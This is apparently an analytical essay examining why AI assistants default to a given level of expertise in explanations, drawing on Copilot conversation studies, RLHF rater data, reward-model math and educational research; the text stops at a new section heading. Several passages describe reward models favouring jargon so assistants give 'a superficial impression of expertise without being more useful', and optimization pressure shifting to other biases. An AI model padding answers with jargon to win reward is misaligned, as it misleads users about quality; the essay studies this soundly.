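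The answers did follow the user's level to some extent. The shares in the table imply that if Copilot had given the same set of answers to users at random, about 59% would have been too advanced and 16% too basic. The actual share that were too advanced was almost the same, but far fewer were too basic. Copilot therefore seems to have been much better at avoiding answers that were too basic for knowledgeable users than answers that were too advanced for novices. The topics could account for part of this, since technical subjects had both more expert users and more expert answers.

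The label for the user's expertise is probably the weakest part of the comparison. GPT-4-Turbo could judge people only by what they typed, and a short question contains little evidence of what someone knows. A microbiologist who asks "why does yoghurt set?" looks like a novice. The true share of novices may therefore be lower than 63.9%, and some answers that seemed too advanced for the user may have been about right. The people who checked the labels saw the same conversations and could have made the same mistake.

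Many of the conversations also had little to do with explanation. Creative and professional writing made up 36% of the sample, programming 24%, and biology only 4%. Someone who asks for a birthday poem shows no expertise in poetry and needs none to use the result. A script can look suitable for a proficient programmer whether or not the user is one, because code uses technical terms. The study does not report how often answers assumed too much expertise when users asked for an explanation.

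The sample also doesn't isolate the default level. Every conversation had at least two user messages, so the 57.4% figure combines Copilot's initial level with any changes it made after its first answer. The figure still counts against the view, because a default that suited novices should have produced more answers for novices than the study found. But a test of first answers to people whose knowledge researchers had measured would be stronger evidence, and the figure describes a 2024 system that newer models have overtaken.

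### Satisfaction and engagement

A supporter of the view could reply that user satisfaction is the real test of fit. Palta and colleagues had a language model estimate satisfaction from the text of each conversation, on a scale from −100 to 100, rather than asking users. The score fell as the user's expertise rose above the assistant's, and became negative once the user was one level ahead. The statistical model accounted for 11% of the variation in satisfaction. When Palta and colleagues used the inferred user instead of the assistant's displayed expertise, underestimating the user also went with lower satisfaction, but the statistical model accounted for only 3% of the variation.

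Satisfaction was more strongly related to gaps in expertise for complex tasks than for simple ones. Palta and colleagues called a task simple if it involved remembering or understanding something, and complex if the user had to apply, analyse, evaluate or create. The correlation between satisfaction and how far the user's expertise exceeded the assistant's was −0.29 for complex tasks and −0.04 for simple ones. For the gap between the user's expertise and the inferred user's, the correlations were −0.15 and 0.02. Most requests for an explanation are about understanding something, so they would count as simple tasks, for which satisfaction barely varied with either gap. A company that relied on satisfaction scores could therefore fail to notice that its explanations were at the wrong level.

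Users at every level generally seemed more satisfied when Copilot sounded at least proficient. Its expertise labels may partly reflect whether it did its job, so this pattern may not be only a preference for expert explanations. Copilot was rated a novice in 17.3% of conversations and a beginner or intermediate in only 5.4%. Since it usually sounded expert, it is unlikely to have sounded like a novice that often by design. Some of the novice-rated conversations may have contained refusals, mistakes or vague replies, which would annoy users whatever their expertise. Mathematics and logic was the only subject with a negative average satisfaction score (−11.0), perhaps because Copilot often got the answer wrong.

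Palta and colleagues measured engagement by the number of words the user wrote in the whole conversation. Expert users wrote more overall, but users at each level tended to write more when the assistant displayed a similar level of expertise. Novices and beginners wrote more with an assistant that sounded like a novice or beginner, even though they seemed more satisfied with an expert one. Palta and colleagues conclude that an assistant should balance high expertise, which all users liked, with a level that matches the user's.

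A novice may write more because the conversation is interesting, or because the assistant keeps failing and they have to repeat the request, so more words from the user are not always a good sign. Repeated requests are a particular concern if the novice label partly identifies failed answers. Length could also affect the labels, since people who write more give GPT-4-Turbo more evidence of what they know. OpenAI has said it does not intend to optimise answers for time users spend on its products without benefit, so a company could reasonably ignore a result like this one.

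Palta and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results are correlations, and they suggest experiments that change the assistant's level of expertise and measure the effect on users. Until someone runs those experiments, the satisfaction scores can't establish that Copilot's level suited its users. The scores do suggest how a company that listened closely to its users could still have too high a default. If people are happier with an assistant that sounds expert, and no less happy when its explanation of something simple is above their level, their reactions give the company little reason to simplify the explanation.

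### What the view predicts

If the default fits the typical user, it should change when the users of a product change. An assistant for hospital staff should explain blood clotting at a higher level than one for the general public, even if both use the same model and receive the same question.

Some evidence supports this view. The specialist medical systems MIND and OpenEvidence answered patients' psychiatric questions about two to three school grades above ChatGPT, as the view would predict if most of their users are clinicians. However, a system built around medical literature could pick up that vocabulary regardless of who uses it. Palta and colleagues also applied their labels to 6,400 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which people from the technology industry are overrepresented. The labels for both users and answers had similar distributions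 to Copilot's, so the comparison does not test whether answers change with users' expertise.

Companies sometimes give different groups of users different defaults. On 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise for signed-out users and people on its free and cheapest plans. It left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's announcement does not mention what either group knows, and shorter answers also cost less to produce. Shorter answers are not necessarily simpler either. In the ELI-Why study, GPT-4's default explanations were almost as short as its elementary ones but used harder words.

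A better test became possible in November 2026, when OpenAI released versions of its models for healthcare developers. Researchers could put the same unlabelled questions to a healthcare version and the ordinary version of the same model, then count the terms each leaves undefined. They would need to switch off web search, because the healthcare versions can use it to search a special index of medical evidence, and text from that index could make their answers more technical. If the healthcare version assumed more expertise, that would support the view, although training on medical text could also have caused the difference, even if OpenAI hadn't considered who the users were.

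Changes over time could separate the typical-user view from its closest rival, the view that the default fits the people who rate the model's answers during training. Suppose a product gains millions of less educated users while the raters remain the same. The default should stay the same if it fits the raters but become simpler if it fits the typical user, perhaps after a delay while the company collects feedback and retrains the model.

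## The view that the default fits the typical rater

Raters usually choose between two answers to a question that somebody else asked. They don't need the answer for anything, and choosing one doesn't test whether they understood it. They also see the answers side by side, while a user normally sees only one. A plain answer about why the sky is blue can look incomplete next to one that explains the fourth-power law of scattering, even if the plain answer is all the person asking wanted. An answer can therefore win by looking thorough and knowledgeable, and training then makes the assistant write more answers like it.

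Raters may reward answers that impress them, or answers that they find easy to follow. Rewarding impressive answers would teach the assistant to display more expertise, while rewarding easy ones would teach it to write for readers with the rater's own level of education. A rater with a physics degree would favour a fairly advanced answer about physics on both counts, but a rater who left school at 18 could be more impressed by an advanced answer and find a simpler one easier to follow.

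Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) come close to stating this view in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They suggest that if the preferred answers in training data contain more jargon, models may learn to use jargon as a proxy for quality and give "a superficial impression of expertise without being more useful". They don't claim that the resulting level matches what raters know, so that part of the view is a hypothesis.

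Models sometimes write harder prose than a question seems to need. On simple questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that models' answers had an average reading ease of 42.8, compared with 52.5 for a human expert's plainer answers. The gap almost disappeared on complex questions. Raters who like thorough answers could have caused this, but the study didn't test causes. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) says, without giving data, that people typically rate thorough explanations higher than brief, vague ones. This is weak support because the comparison leaves out answers that are brief but precise.

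### How a mild preference can become a near-fixed default

A reward model gives every answer a score, r. Developers often assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how likely raters are to prefer one answer:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wider gap brings it closer to 0% or 100%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

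When developers then train the assistant on these scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The strength of the penalty is β. If this training reached its theoretical optimum, the probability of each answer would be proportional to:

starting probability × e^(r/β)

In an invented example, every question has one plain and one technical answer, and the starting model gives each half the time. Raters prefer the technical answer 60% of the time, so the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a technical answer by e^4.05, or about 58. The trained model then gives the technical answer about 98% of the time, even though raters prefer the plain one 40% of the time.

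| Raters preferring the technical answer | β | Technical answers before training | Technical answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 50% | 69% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 50% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 10% | 87% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 50% | 12% |

With β = 1 and even starting odds, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly. A smaller β exaggerates the split in the majority's favour. Both results hold whether every rater slightly prefers technical answers or the raters disagree strongly with one another.

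The formula simplifies real training. Answers differ in accuracy as well as difficulty, and a technical answer that contains a mistake may get a lower rating. Developers also stop training long before the model reaches the optimum. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected ratings and trained models on them. One run used a penalty of only 0.003, at which the formula predicts that a model will almost always give the higher-reward answer, even when the gap in reward is small. But the run lasted just 64 steps. The formula gives the direction of the pressure and how strong it could become, but it doesn't predict the level of expertise a particular assistant will assume.

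Direct comparisons can also record preferences that scoring each answer separately misses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters had to choose a winner unless both answers were too bad to compare. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A slight preference for technical vocabulary could decide such pairs, but so could any other difference between the answers.

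### What raters rewarded in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 allows a rough check of whether raters prefer difficult answers, because its raters scored complexity separately from helpfulness. It contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations, so the raters were mostly judging answers to other people's questions. The roughly 1,000 raters were all based in the United States and hired through the data company Scale AI. At least three of them scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five scales. The guidelines define the complexity scale roughly as follows.

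| Score | Name | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Basic | Children and anyone with a working command of the language can understand it |
| 1 | Simple | Readers may need some elementary or middle schooling |
| 2 | Intermediate | People who finished high school can probably understand it |
| 3 | Advanced | A student majoring in the subject could have written it and would understand it |
| 4 | Expert | An expert could have written it, using professional vocabulary |

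The lower scores on this scale describe who can understand an answer, which is close to the assumed reader, while the top score describes who could have written it, which is displayed expertise. A high average would therefore be hard to interpret, but the average was 1.70, slightly below the score for a high-school reader. Most of the answers came from NVIDIA's own models, so the average describes the answers the raters were given and doesn't show what level they wanted.

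Complexity had a correlation of only 0.18 with helpfulness, accounting for about 3% of its variation, while correctness had a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues welcome the weak correlation with complexity because a reward model trained on such ratings is unlikely to treat complex language as helpful. Raters also agreed less about complexity than about helpfulness (0.43 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), which would weaken any correlation between the two. Even a correlation this small could matter if training exaggerated it. But stronger models may write answers that are both more complex and more accurate, which could produce the correlation even if raters didn't like complexity.

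A second clue comes from the reward models trained on HelpSteer2, which predict all five scores. Wang and colleagues searched for the score weights that best identified the preferred answers in RewardBench, a test made of answer pairs. For the smaller of two reward models, the best weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. With the other scores equal, the more complex and less wordy answer was more likely to be preferred. GPT-4's default explanations in the ELI-Why study had a similar combination of complexity and brevity.

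RewardBench is a poor guide to what people want from an explanation, though, because it includes pairs about mathematics, code and safety. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some pairs in RewardBench's chat section. When the HelpSteer2 team used two common methods to train assistants on the reward model's scores, they used only the weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, not the other two.

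Another method, SteerLM, trains a model to write answers that match a requested set of scores. The model learned from raters' judgements what each complexity score means, but the developers chose the default. Wang and colleagues set it to 2, because that produced better answers than the 4 they had used with an earlier dataset. A 2 on their scale means an answer for someone who finished high school.

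### Who the raters are

If raters favour answers they can follow, their education affects which answers they prefer. HelpSteer2's raters had no particular expertise in programming, so its developers removed prompts that contained code. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 raters, including specialists, from 77 countries and regions for the larger HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. The requirements were less strict for general questions, which make up 46% of the dataset. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data.

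Requiring raters to have a degree makes sense for checking facts, but it could also raise the level of expertise that explanations assume. A physics graduate is unlikely to mark down an answer about the sky for not defining "wavelength", and may find a definition tedious.

Other datasets have used raters' education as a qualification. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes MultiPref, whose creators judged raters' expertise partly by asking whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a vendor generally looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree, even for its non-technical pool, although they worked on tasks in which a model operates a computer. None of this shows who rated answers for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often justify choices such as raters' qualifications only partly, or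 not at all.

The effect of education on ratings may also be small. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), highly educated staff with special training and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of answers. Each group could prefer one answer or rate the two equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. But the prompts included mathematics, tables and logical reasoning, where accuracy probably decided many comparisons. The groups could disagree more about how technical an explanation should be. Educated raters also do not necessarily want difficult text, if Hsu and colleagues are right that their annotators favoured a high-school level.

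### Whether reward models favour technical text

A reward model can exaggerate a pattern in the raters' choices, or pick up one the raters never intended. To test for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each, rewrote it with more jargon, and then rewrote the result in plainer language. Three people compared the two rewrites of each answer, so incidental changes, such as tidier grammar, should affect both versions.

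The researchers aimed for pairs of roughly equal length but controlled length only loosely. In their example, the plain sentence uses nine words to say that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version has 15 words, including "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Few assistants would write that to a stranger, so the test is more about gratuitous jargon than about an ordinary step up in level.

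The four reward models scored the jargon higher far more often than people preferred it. On average, their choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, the one with jargon won 54.4% of the time. Under the formula above, with β = 0.1 and even starting odds, that preference would produce technical answers about 85% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these choices as human, but the data came from the Skywork collection, which Wang and colleagues describe in HelpSteer3-Preference as combining datasets labelled by people or by language models. Some of the preference for jargon may therefore have come from other models.

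People liked jargon less in the controlled pairs than the choices in the training data suggested. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the jargon may have been more noticeable when it was the main difference between two answers. In ordinary data, jargon may also accompany better answers, since someone who knows the subject is more likely to use its terms. A reward model could learn that association and then reward jargon even when it doesn't come with a better answer. If so, the default would fit the reward model's preferences, which are a distorted version of the raters' preferences.

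Results from other tests are less consistent. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of rewriting an answer twice and used it to test several leading reward models. Simply comparing the scores of complex and simple answers suggested a much larger effect of complexity than the rewritten pairs did. One reward model, designed to avoid known biases such as a preference for length, may even have penalised complexity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar split for length: one reward model favoured wordy answers, while state-of-the-art ones sometimes penalised them. If reward models set the default, two companies with similar raters could still end up with language models that assume different levels of expertise.

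Developers can also correct a reward model without hiring new raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer contained extra jargon. The model's disagreement with people on the jargon pairs fell by 17.1 percentage points, and its overall performance on RewardBench hardly changed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that fixing one bias can shift optimization pressure to others, so an assistant that stops earning reward for jargon might start writing longer answers instead.

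### When guidelines, models or users do the rating

Company guidelines now partly determine ratings that might once have depended on raters' own tastes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, raters of code were asked to check that it had enough comments to be readable. Comments help learners, so this instruction could shift the default towards beginners, whatever an experienced programmer prefers. A supporter of the rater view can reply that guidelines often don't specify what level of expertise to assume. HelpSteer2's guidelines explain how to score complexity, but not which score is best for a user who hasn't stated their expertise.

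Language models have also replaced some human raters. Wang and colleagues note in HelpSteer3-Preference that two earlier datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 to judge answers, and that GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. If human ratings shaped the level of expertise GPT-4 assumes, its judgements could pass that level on to a new model whose typical rater is another assistant.

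Some developers give a model a rubric, or checklist, for scoring answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of a rubric's weight, and answers that met more of them tended to be longer. Under such a rubric, an answer earns credit for mentioning the fourth-power law and almost none for leaving it out. The rubric could therefore reward thoroughness much as the supposed human rater does.

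Users can also be raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two answers, and presumes that OpenAI will train a future reward model on such choices. Someone who asked the question knows better than a paid rater whether an answer helped. They may still choose the answer that looks more expert, since Copilot's users also seemed more satisfied when Copilot sounded proficient. If they do, the typical-user view and the rater view would both predict a default that is too advanced for many users.

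### Whether the level was there before the ratings

The default could come from earlier stages of training. Joshi and colleagues suspected that earlier training explained some of GPT-4's simple answers. This is hard to test by comparing a base model, which has only had pretraining, with the finished assistant, because a base model continues a text instead of answering a question. Researchers have to show it a few example answers to get an explanation, and those examples suggest a level of expertise.

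The experiments in HelpSteer2 allow a narrower comparison, between models trained on example answers and models also trained on ratings. All the models started from the same pretrained version of Llama 3 70B. The results include the average length of answers but not their complexity.

| Example answers | Further training based on ratings | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Assistant | None | 676 |
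| Open Assistant | SteerLM | 1,001 |
| Daring Anteater | None | 1,514 |
| Daring Anteater | DPO | 1,532 |
| Daring Anteater | PPO | 1,497 |
| Daring Anteater | SteerLM | 1,444 |

Open Assistant is a crowdsourced collection of example answers, while models wrote about 93% of Daring Anteater. PPO trains an assistant on a reward model's scores, and DPO trains it directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Replacing the example answers more than doubled the average answer length, but training on ratings then changed that length by less than 5%. With the Open Assistant examples, SteerLM made answers 48% longer, though its developers had also requested a particular verbosity.

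At least for length, the example answers therefore mattered more than the ratings. This counts against a simple version of the rater view, but not decisively. A longer answer isn't necessarily written for a more expert reader, and the reward for PPO contained no separate term for complexity or verbosity. Also, most of the answers in Daring Anteater came from models that had already been through this kind of training. If raters had influenced how those models wrote, the raters' preferences could have reached the new assistant through the examples.

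### What the view predicts

If the default fits the typical rater, changing the raters should change the default even when the users stay the same. Researchers could ask graduates and people without degrees to compare the same pairs of explanations, train a reward model on each group's choices, and use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same assistant. They could then give both copies the same questions, with no information about the user, and count how many technical terms each leaves undefined.

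Even a small difference between the groups might show up in the assistants' answers. In another invented example, graduates prefer the technical answer 55% of the time and the others 45%. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the formula predicts that the assistant trained on graduates' ratings will give technical answers 88% of the time, and the other assistant 12%. If the two assistants wrote at the same level despite a difference like this, the rater view would be hard to defend.

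An easier experiment would be to train assistants with the reward models from before and after the correction for jargon, and compare how simply they explain things. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how the correction changed the scores, but Reber and colleagues caution that it isn't clear how a reward model's response to an attribute affects the assistant trained with it. A simpler default after the correction would support the claim that reward models set the level, but it wouldn't establish that raters' preferences had caused the original default.

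Researchers could also test whether raters choose answers they admire but can't fully follow. They could ask raters to explain each answer in their own words before choosing, then train an assistant on those choices. If it explained things more simply than an assistant trained on ordinary comparisons, that would suggest that raters ordinarily do choose such answers.

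## The view that the default is a hedge across possible readers

A worried patient, a nursing student or a cardiologist could ask "Why does my blood pressure drop when I stand up?", and an assistant often can't tell which of them is asking. If it writes for whoever asks most often, it may fail the reader with the most to lose. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about a drug interaction are nurses and 40% are patients. An answer written for nurses would suit the majority, but a patient who misread it could take a dangerous dose, while a nurse who got an answer written for patients would lose only a minute.

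On this view, the default is a hedge against uncertainty about the reader. The model may explain at a single level that does little harm if it doesn't suit the reader, or combine several levels in one answer, for example by putting a plain summary before the technical detail.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses similar reasoning for requests that could lead to harm. It suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. The concern there is how many of the senders are malicious and how much damage they could do. The passage doesn't apply the exercise to the depth of an explanation, so the idea of a hedged default is a hypothesis.

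### Choosing a single level

Suppose a model has to give every reader the same answer, at one of several levels from novice to expert. An answer that is too low costs the reader an amount *a* for each level of the gap, and one that is too high costs *b* for each level. Raising the answer from level *k* to the next level up costs everyone at level *k* or below an extra *b*, and saves everyone above it *a*. If F(*k*) is the share of readers at level *k* or below, the average cost changes by:

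*b* × F(*k*) − *a* × (1 − F(*k*))

The change is negative, and so an improvement, when F(*k*) is less than *a*/(*a* + *b*). The best level is therefore the lowest one at which the cumulative share of readers reaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the fraction is one half and the answer should suit the median reader.

The table applies the rule to the Bing Copilot users whose expertise Palta and colleagues estimated.

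| Level | Share of users | Cumulative share | Best level if *a*/*b* is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 63.9% | 63.9% | below 1.8 |
| Beginner | 12.6% | 76.5% | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Intermediate | 16.7% | 93.2% | 3.3 to 13.7 |
| Proficient | 5.2% | 98.4% | 13.7 to 61.5 |
| Expert | 1.6% | 100% | above 61.5 |

If an answer that is too simple does as much harm per level as one that is too hard, the best answer is one for novices. A higher level is better only if the too-simple answer does almost twice as much harm per level, and an answer for proficient readers is best only if it does nearly 14 times as much. Copilot's answers most often suited an intermediate reader, which would be the best single level only if the too-simple answer did between 3.3 and 13.7 times as much harm. That seems unlikely if a confused reader gets nothing from the answer and a bored one just skims it.

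The result depends heavily on the estimates of users' expertise, which may be too low. If a third of the people labelled novices really had intermediate knowledge, an intermediate answer would be best once *a* was just over 1.2 times *b*. Copilot's usual level could then be a sensible hedge.

It also depends on the assumption that each extra level of mismatch does the same amount of harm. A reader who is lost may be just as lost whether the answer is one level too high or four. If only the direction of a mismatch matters and not its size, the novice answer stays best until *a* is about 2.6 times *b*. An intermediate answer is then best for a narrow range. Above a ratio of about 3.3, an expert answer is best, because almost all other readers already find the intermediate answer too hard, and a harder one does them no further harm.

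### What a mismatch costs learners

Research on teaching has found that explanations that help novices can hinder people who already know the material, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) attributes it to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new pieces of information at a time. Novices need the explanation to connect those pieces, but more knowledgeable learners have to reconcile it with what they already know, which leaves less capacity for learning something new. The "experts" in these studies are often just people with more practice at a narrow task.

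In one series of experiments, Kalyuga and two colleagues trained the same people over several weeks to work with electrical wiring diagrams. At first, the trainees learned best from diagrams with explanatory text embedded in them. After intensive training they did better with the diagrams alone, which they also found easier to process.

Kalyuga's review lists effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The benefit of extra support to novices is a rough estimate of *b*, because they would lose that benefit without the support. Its harm to more knowledgeable learners is a rough estimate of *a*.

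| Extra support | Novices' gain | Knowledgeable learners' loss | Loss ÷ gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in wiring diagrams (operation and troubleshooting test) | 1.67 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Text in wiring diagrams (fault-finding test) | 1.89 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Narration added to animated diagrams | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Definitions beside words, not in a glossary (1998, school pupils and university students) | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
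| Definitions beside words, not in a glossary (1998, lower- and higher-ability school students) | 0.13 | 0.53 | 4.1 |
| Definitions beside words, not in a glossary (1999, school and university students) | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.7 |

In four of the six rows, the novices gained more than the others lost. With Copilot's mix of users, those ratios would favour an answer for novices. The ratio of 4.1 would favour an intermediate answer, but it is high mainly because the novices gained so little. These figures are very rough because the groups had 17 to 84 people, the spread of scores may differ between groups, and none of the experiments compared explanations exactly one level apart.

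How much a simple explanation hinders a reader also depends on what the reader wants from it. Kalyuga describes a 1996 experiment in which McNamara and colleagues added explanations to a science text. Readers who knew little did better with the fuller text. Those who knew more did better with the sparser text on questions that required inference or problem solving, but better with the fuller one on questions about what the text stated. An explanation that is too basic may therefore not hinder a specialist who is just looking up a fact.

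The harm to knowledgeable learners is less certain than the benefit to novices. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (2018) notes that support for novices may not harm more advanced learners when the gap in knowledge is small. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* (2023) concludes that repeated content hinders people with high prior knowledge, but bases this on only four studies. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* (2026) describes conflicting findings, including one in which worked examples taught mathematical argument particularly well to students who already knew more. If *a* is often close to zero, the case for a simple default is stronger.

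### What readers notice, and what they miss

In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of the kind an assistant might write. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to read summaries of research papers at three levels. In the first of three studies, a science writer wrote one version for a high-school student and one for a college-educated adult, and assembled a third for researchers from the papers' own sentences. Each of the 199 participants read one summary at each level, each about a different paper.

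On a five-point scale, people who had never heard of a topic rated the plainest summaries 1.49 points easier to read than the researcher versions. They were also 1.16 points more confident that they had understood the plain summaries, and found them more interesting. The people most familiar with a topic gave all three versions similar ratings. Judged by ratings alone, knowledgeable readers lose almost nothing when a summary is too simple, so the plainest version would be the best hedge.

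The behaviour of the readers most familiar with the topic suggests that plain summaries do put them at a disadvantage. Each summary had five sections that participants had to click to open, and these readers left about 0.7 more sections unopened in the plainest version than in the researcher version. In the second study, where GPT-3 wrote the simpler versions, the difference was 0.9. Participants most often skipped the section on the research's limitations, so a knowledgeable reader could be happy with a plain summary and still miss the main reason to doubt the finding.

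The evidence on knowledgeable readers is fairly thin. In the first study, only 26 of 597 familiarity ratings were a 4 out of 5, and none was a 5. In the second, 54 of 573 were a 5, meaning the person had written research papers on the topic. Some of those 5s may be false, because August and colleagues had relaxed their recruitment criteria for that study and had to remove more people who admitted cheating. The pattern was different in the third study, where moderately familiar readers skipped more of the medium version than of the plainest or the researcher version.

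August and colleagues also measured readers' confidence rather than their comprehension. They cite earlier research in which simplified summaries made readers overconfident, so novices may have understood less than their ratings suggest. The learning experiments tested what people could do afterwards, but a learner who scores well may still find the explanation patronising.

A developer could therefore choose different defaults for the same users, depending on whether it estimated the harm from each kind of mismatch using ratings or tests. Satisfaction might not be enough to choose a default at all. On simple tasks, Copilot users' estimated satisfaction hardly varied with mismatches, which would put both harms near zero and give the rule little basis for a choice.

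### Putting several levels in one answer

With a layered answer, a model doesn't have to choose a single level of expertise. The answer begins with a summary that almost anyone can follow, defines technical terms as they come up, and leaves advanced detail for the end. Here is an invented answer to why salt melts ice, divided into its layers.

| Layer | Text | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain summary | Salt melts ice because salty water freezes at a lower temperature than pure water. | 14 |
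| Mechanism, with a term defined | Ice near its melting point has a thin film of liquid water on it, and molecules (the tiny particles that make up water) constantly pass between the two. Salt dissolves in the film and slows the return of molecules to the ice, so the ice loses more molecules than it gains. | 51 |
| Technical detail | Chemists call this freezing-point depression. For dilute solutions it is proportional to the number of dissolved particles, at about 1.86 degrees for each mole of particles per kilogram of water. Table salt splits into two ions, so 58 grams (one mole) in a kilogram of water should lower the freezing point by about 3.7 degrees. | 55 |

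The full answer has 120 words. A ten-year-old needs only the first 14, but has to realise that the rest is optional. A chemistry student who wants the formula has to read 65 words before reaching it, and a reader who is satisfied with the mechanism still has 55 words left. Every reader gets something useful, but in a longer answer than one written just for them.

In their third study, August and colleagues had GPT-3.5 simplify the researcher summaries one sentence at a time, with instructions to explain details instead of removing them. The plainest versions kept about 98% of the information but averaged 1,005 words, compared with 483 for the researcher versions. In the second study, GPT-3's plainest summaries averaged 259 words but kept only 42% of the information.

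The longer summaries also helped novices less. People with no knowledge of the topic rated them 0.36 points easier than the researcher versions, compared with 1.64 points for the short ones. The two studies used different models and prompts, so length may not be the only cause. A layered answer might be easier for novices than the longer summaries were, because it gives them a short version first.

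Definitions can also hinder readers, depending on where they are placed. In the glossary experiments in Kalyuga's review, fifth-grade pupils understood a text better when each definition was directly above the unfamiliar word, but university students did better when the same definitions were all in a glossary at the end. An assistant that defines terms in passing therefore helps readers who need the definitions but somewhat hinders those who don't.

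An experiment with Shakespeare's plays, described by the Chartered College of Teaching, suggests that experts find it hard to skip explanations of what they already know. Novices learned more from extracts with a modern translation and notes embedded line by line, while Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone. The experts given the notes couldn't help checking them against their own interpretations, which distracted them from the play.

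### How ratings could produce a hedge that nobody planned

A model could learn to hedge even if its developer never considered the range of possible readers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", meaning information the reward model doesn't have. A rater's expertise is one example. A physicist and a history teacher may prefer different explanations of the same thing, but a standard reward model receives only the question and the answers, not information about the rater.

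Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Suppose, in an invented example, that raters compare a plain, a layered and a technical answer to the same question.

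| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Plain | Layered | Technical |
| 35% | Technical | Layered | Plain |
| 25% | Layered | Plain | Technical |

The layered answer beats the plain one 60% of the time and the technical one 65% of the time, an average of 62.5%. The plain answer averages 52.5% and the technical one 35%. The reward model will therefore score the layered answer highest, although only a quarter of raters would rank it first. Further training would push the assistant towards layered answers if it already wrote them sometimes.

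Such a hedge can differ greatly from the one the cost rule gives, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. That slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

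Raters could remove a definition in the same way. Suppose 70% of them know a term and find its definition mildly tedious, a loss of 1 point, while the other 30% can't follow the answer without it and gain 10 points. On average the definition is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1, or 2.3 points, but the answer that contains it loses 70% of the comparisons. If raters compared only these two answers, the reward model would learn to score the answer without the definition higher, even though 30% of raters can't follow it.

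The Borda count ranks answers by their average benefit under some conditions, such as when raters' disagreements are random noise that is the same for every answer. Disagreements about the level of an explanation probably don't meet that condition, because expertise makes technical answers more useful to a rater and plain ones less useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

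A hedge that comes from ratings is a compromise between raters, who may not resemble the users. If all the raters are graduates, the default might suit graduates of many subjects and still be too hard for someone who left school at 16. That kind of hedge would be hard to distinguish from a default that fits the typical rater.

### How people address mixed audiences

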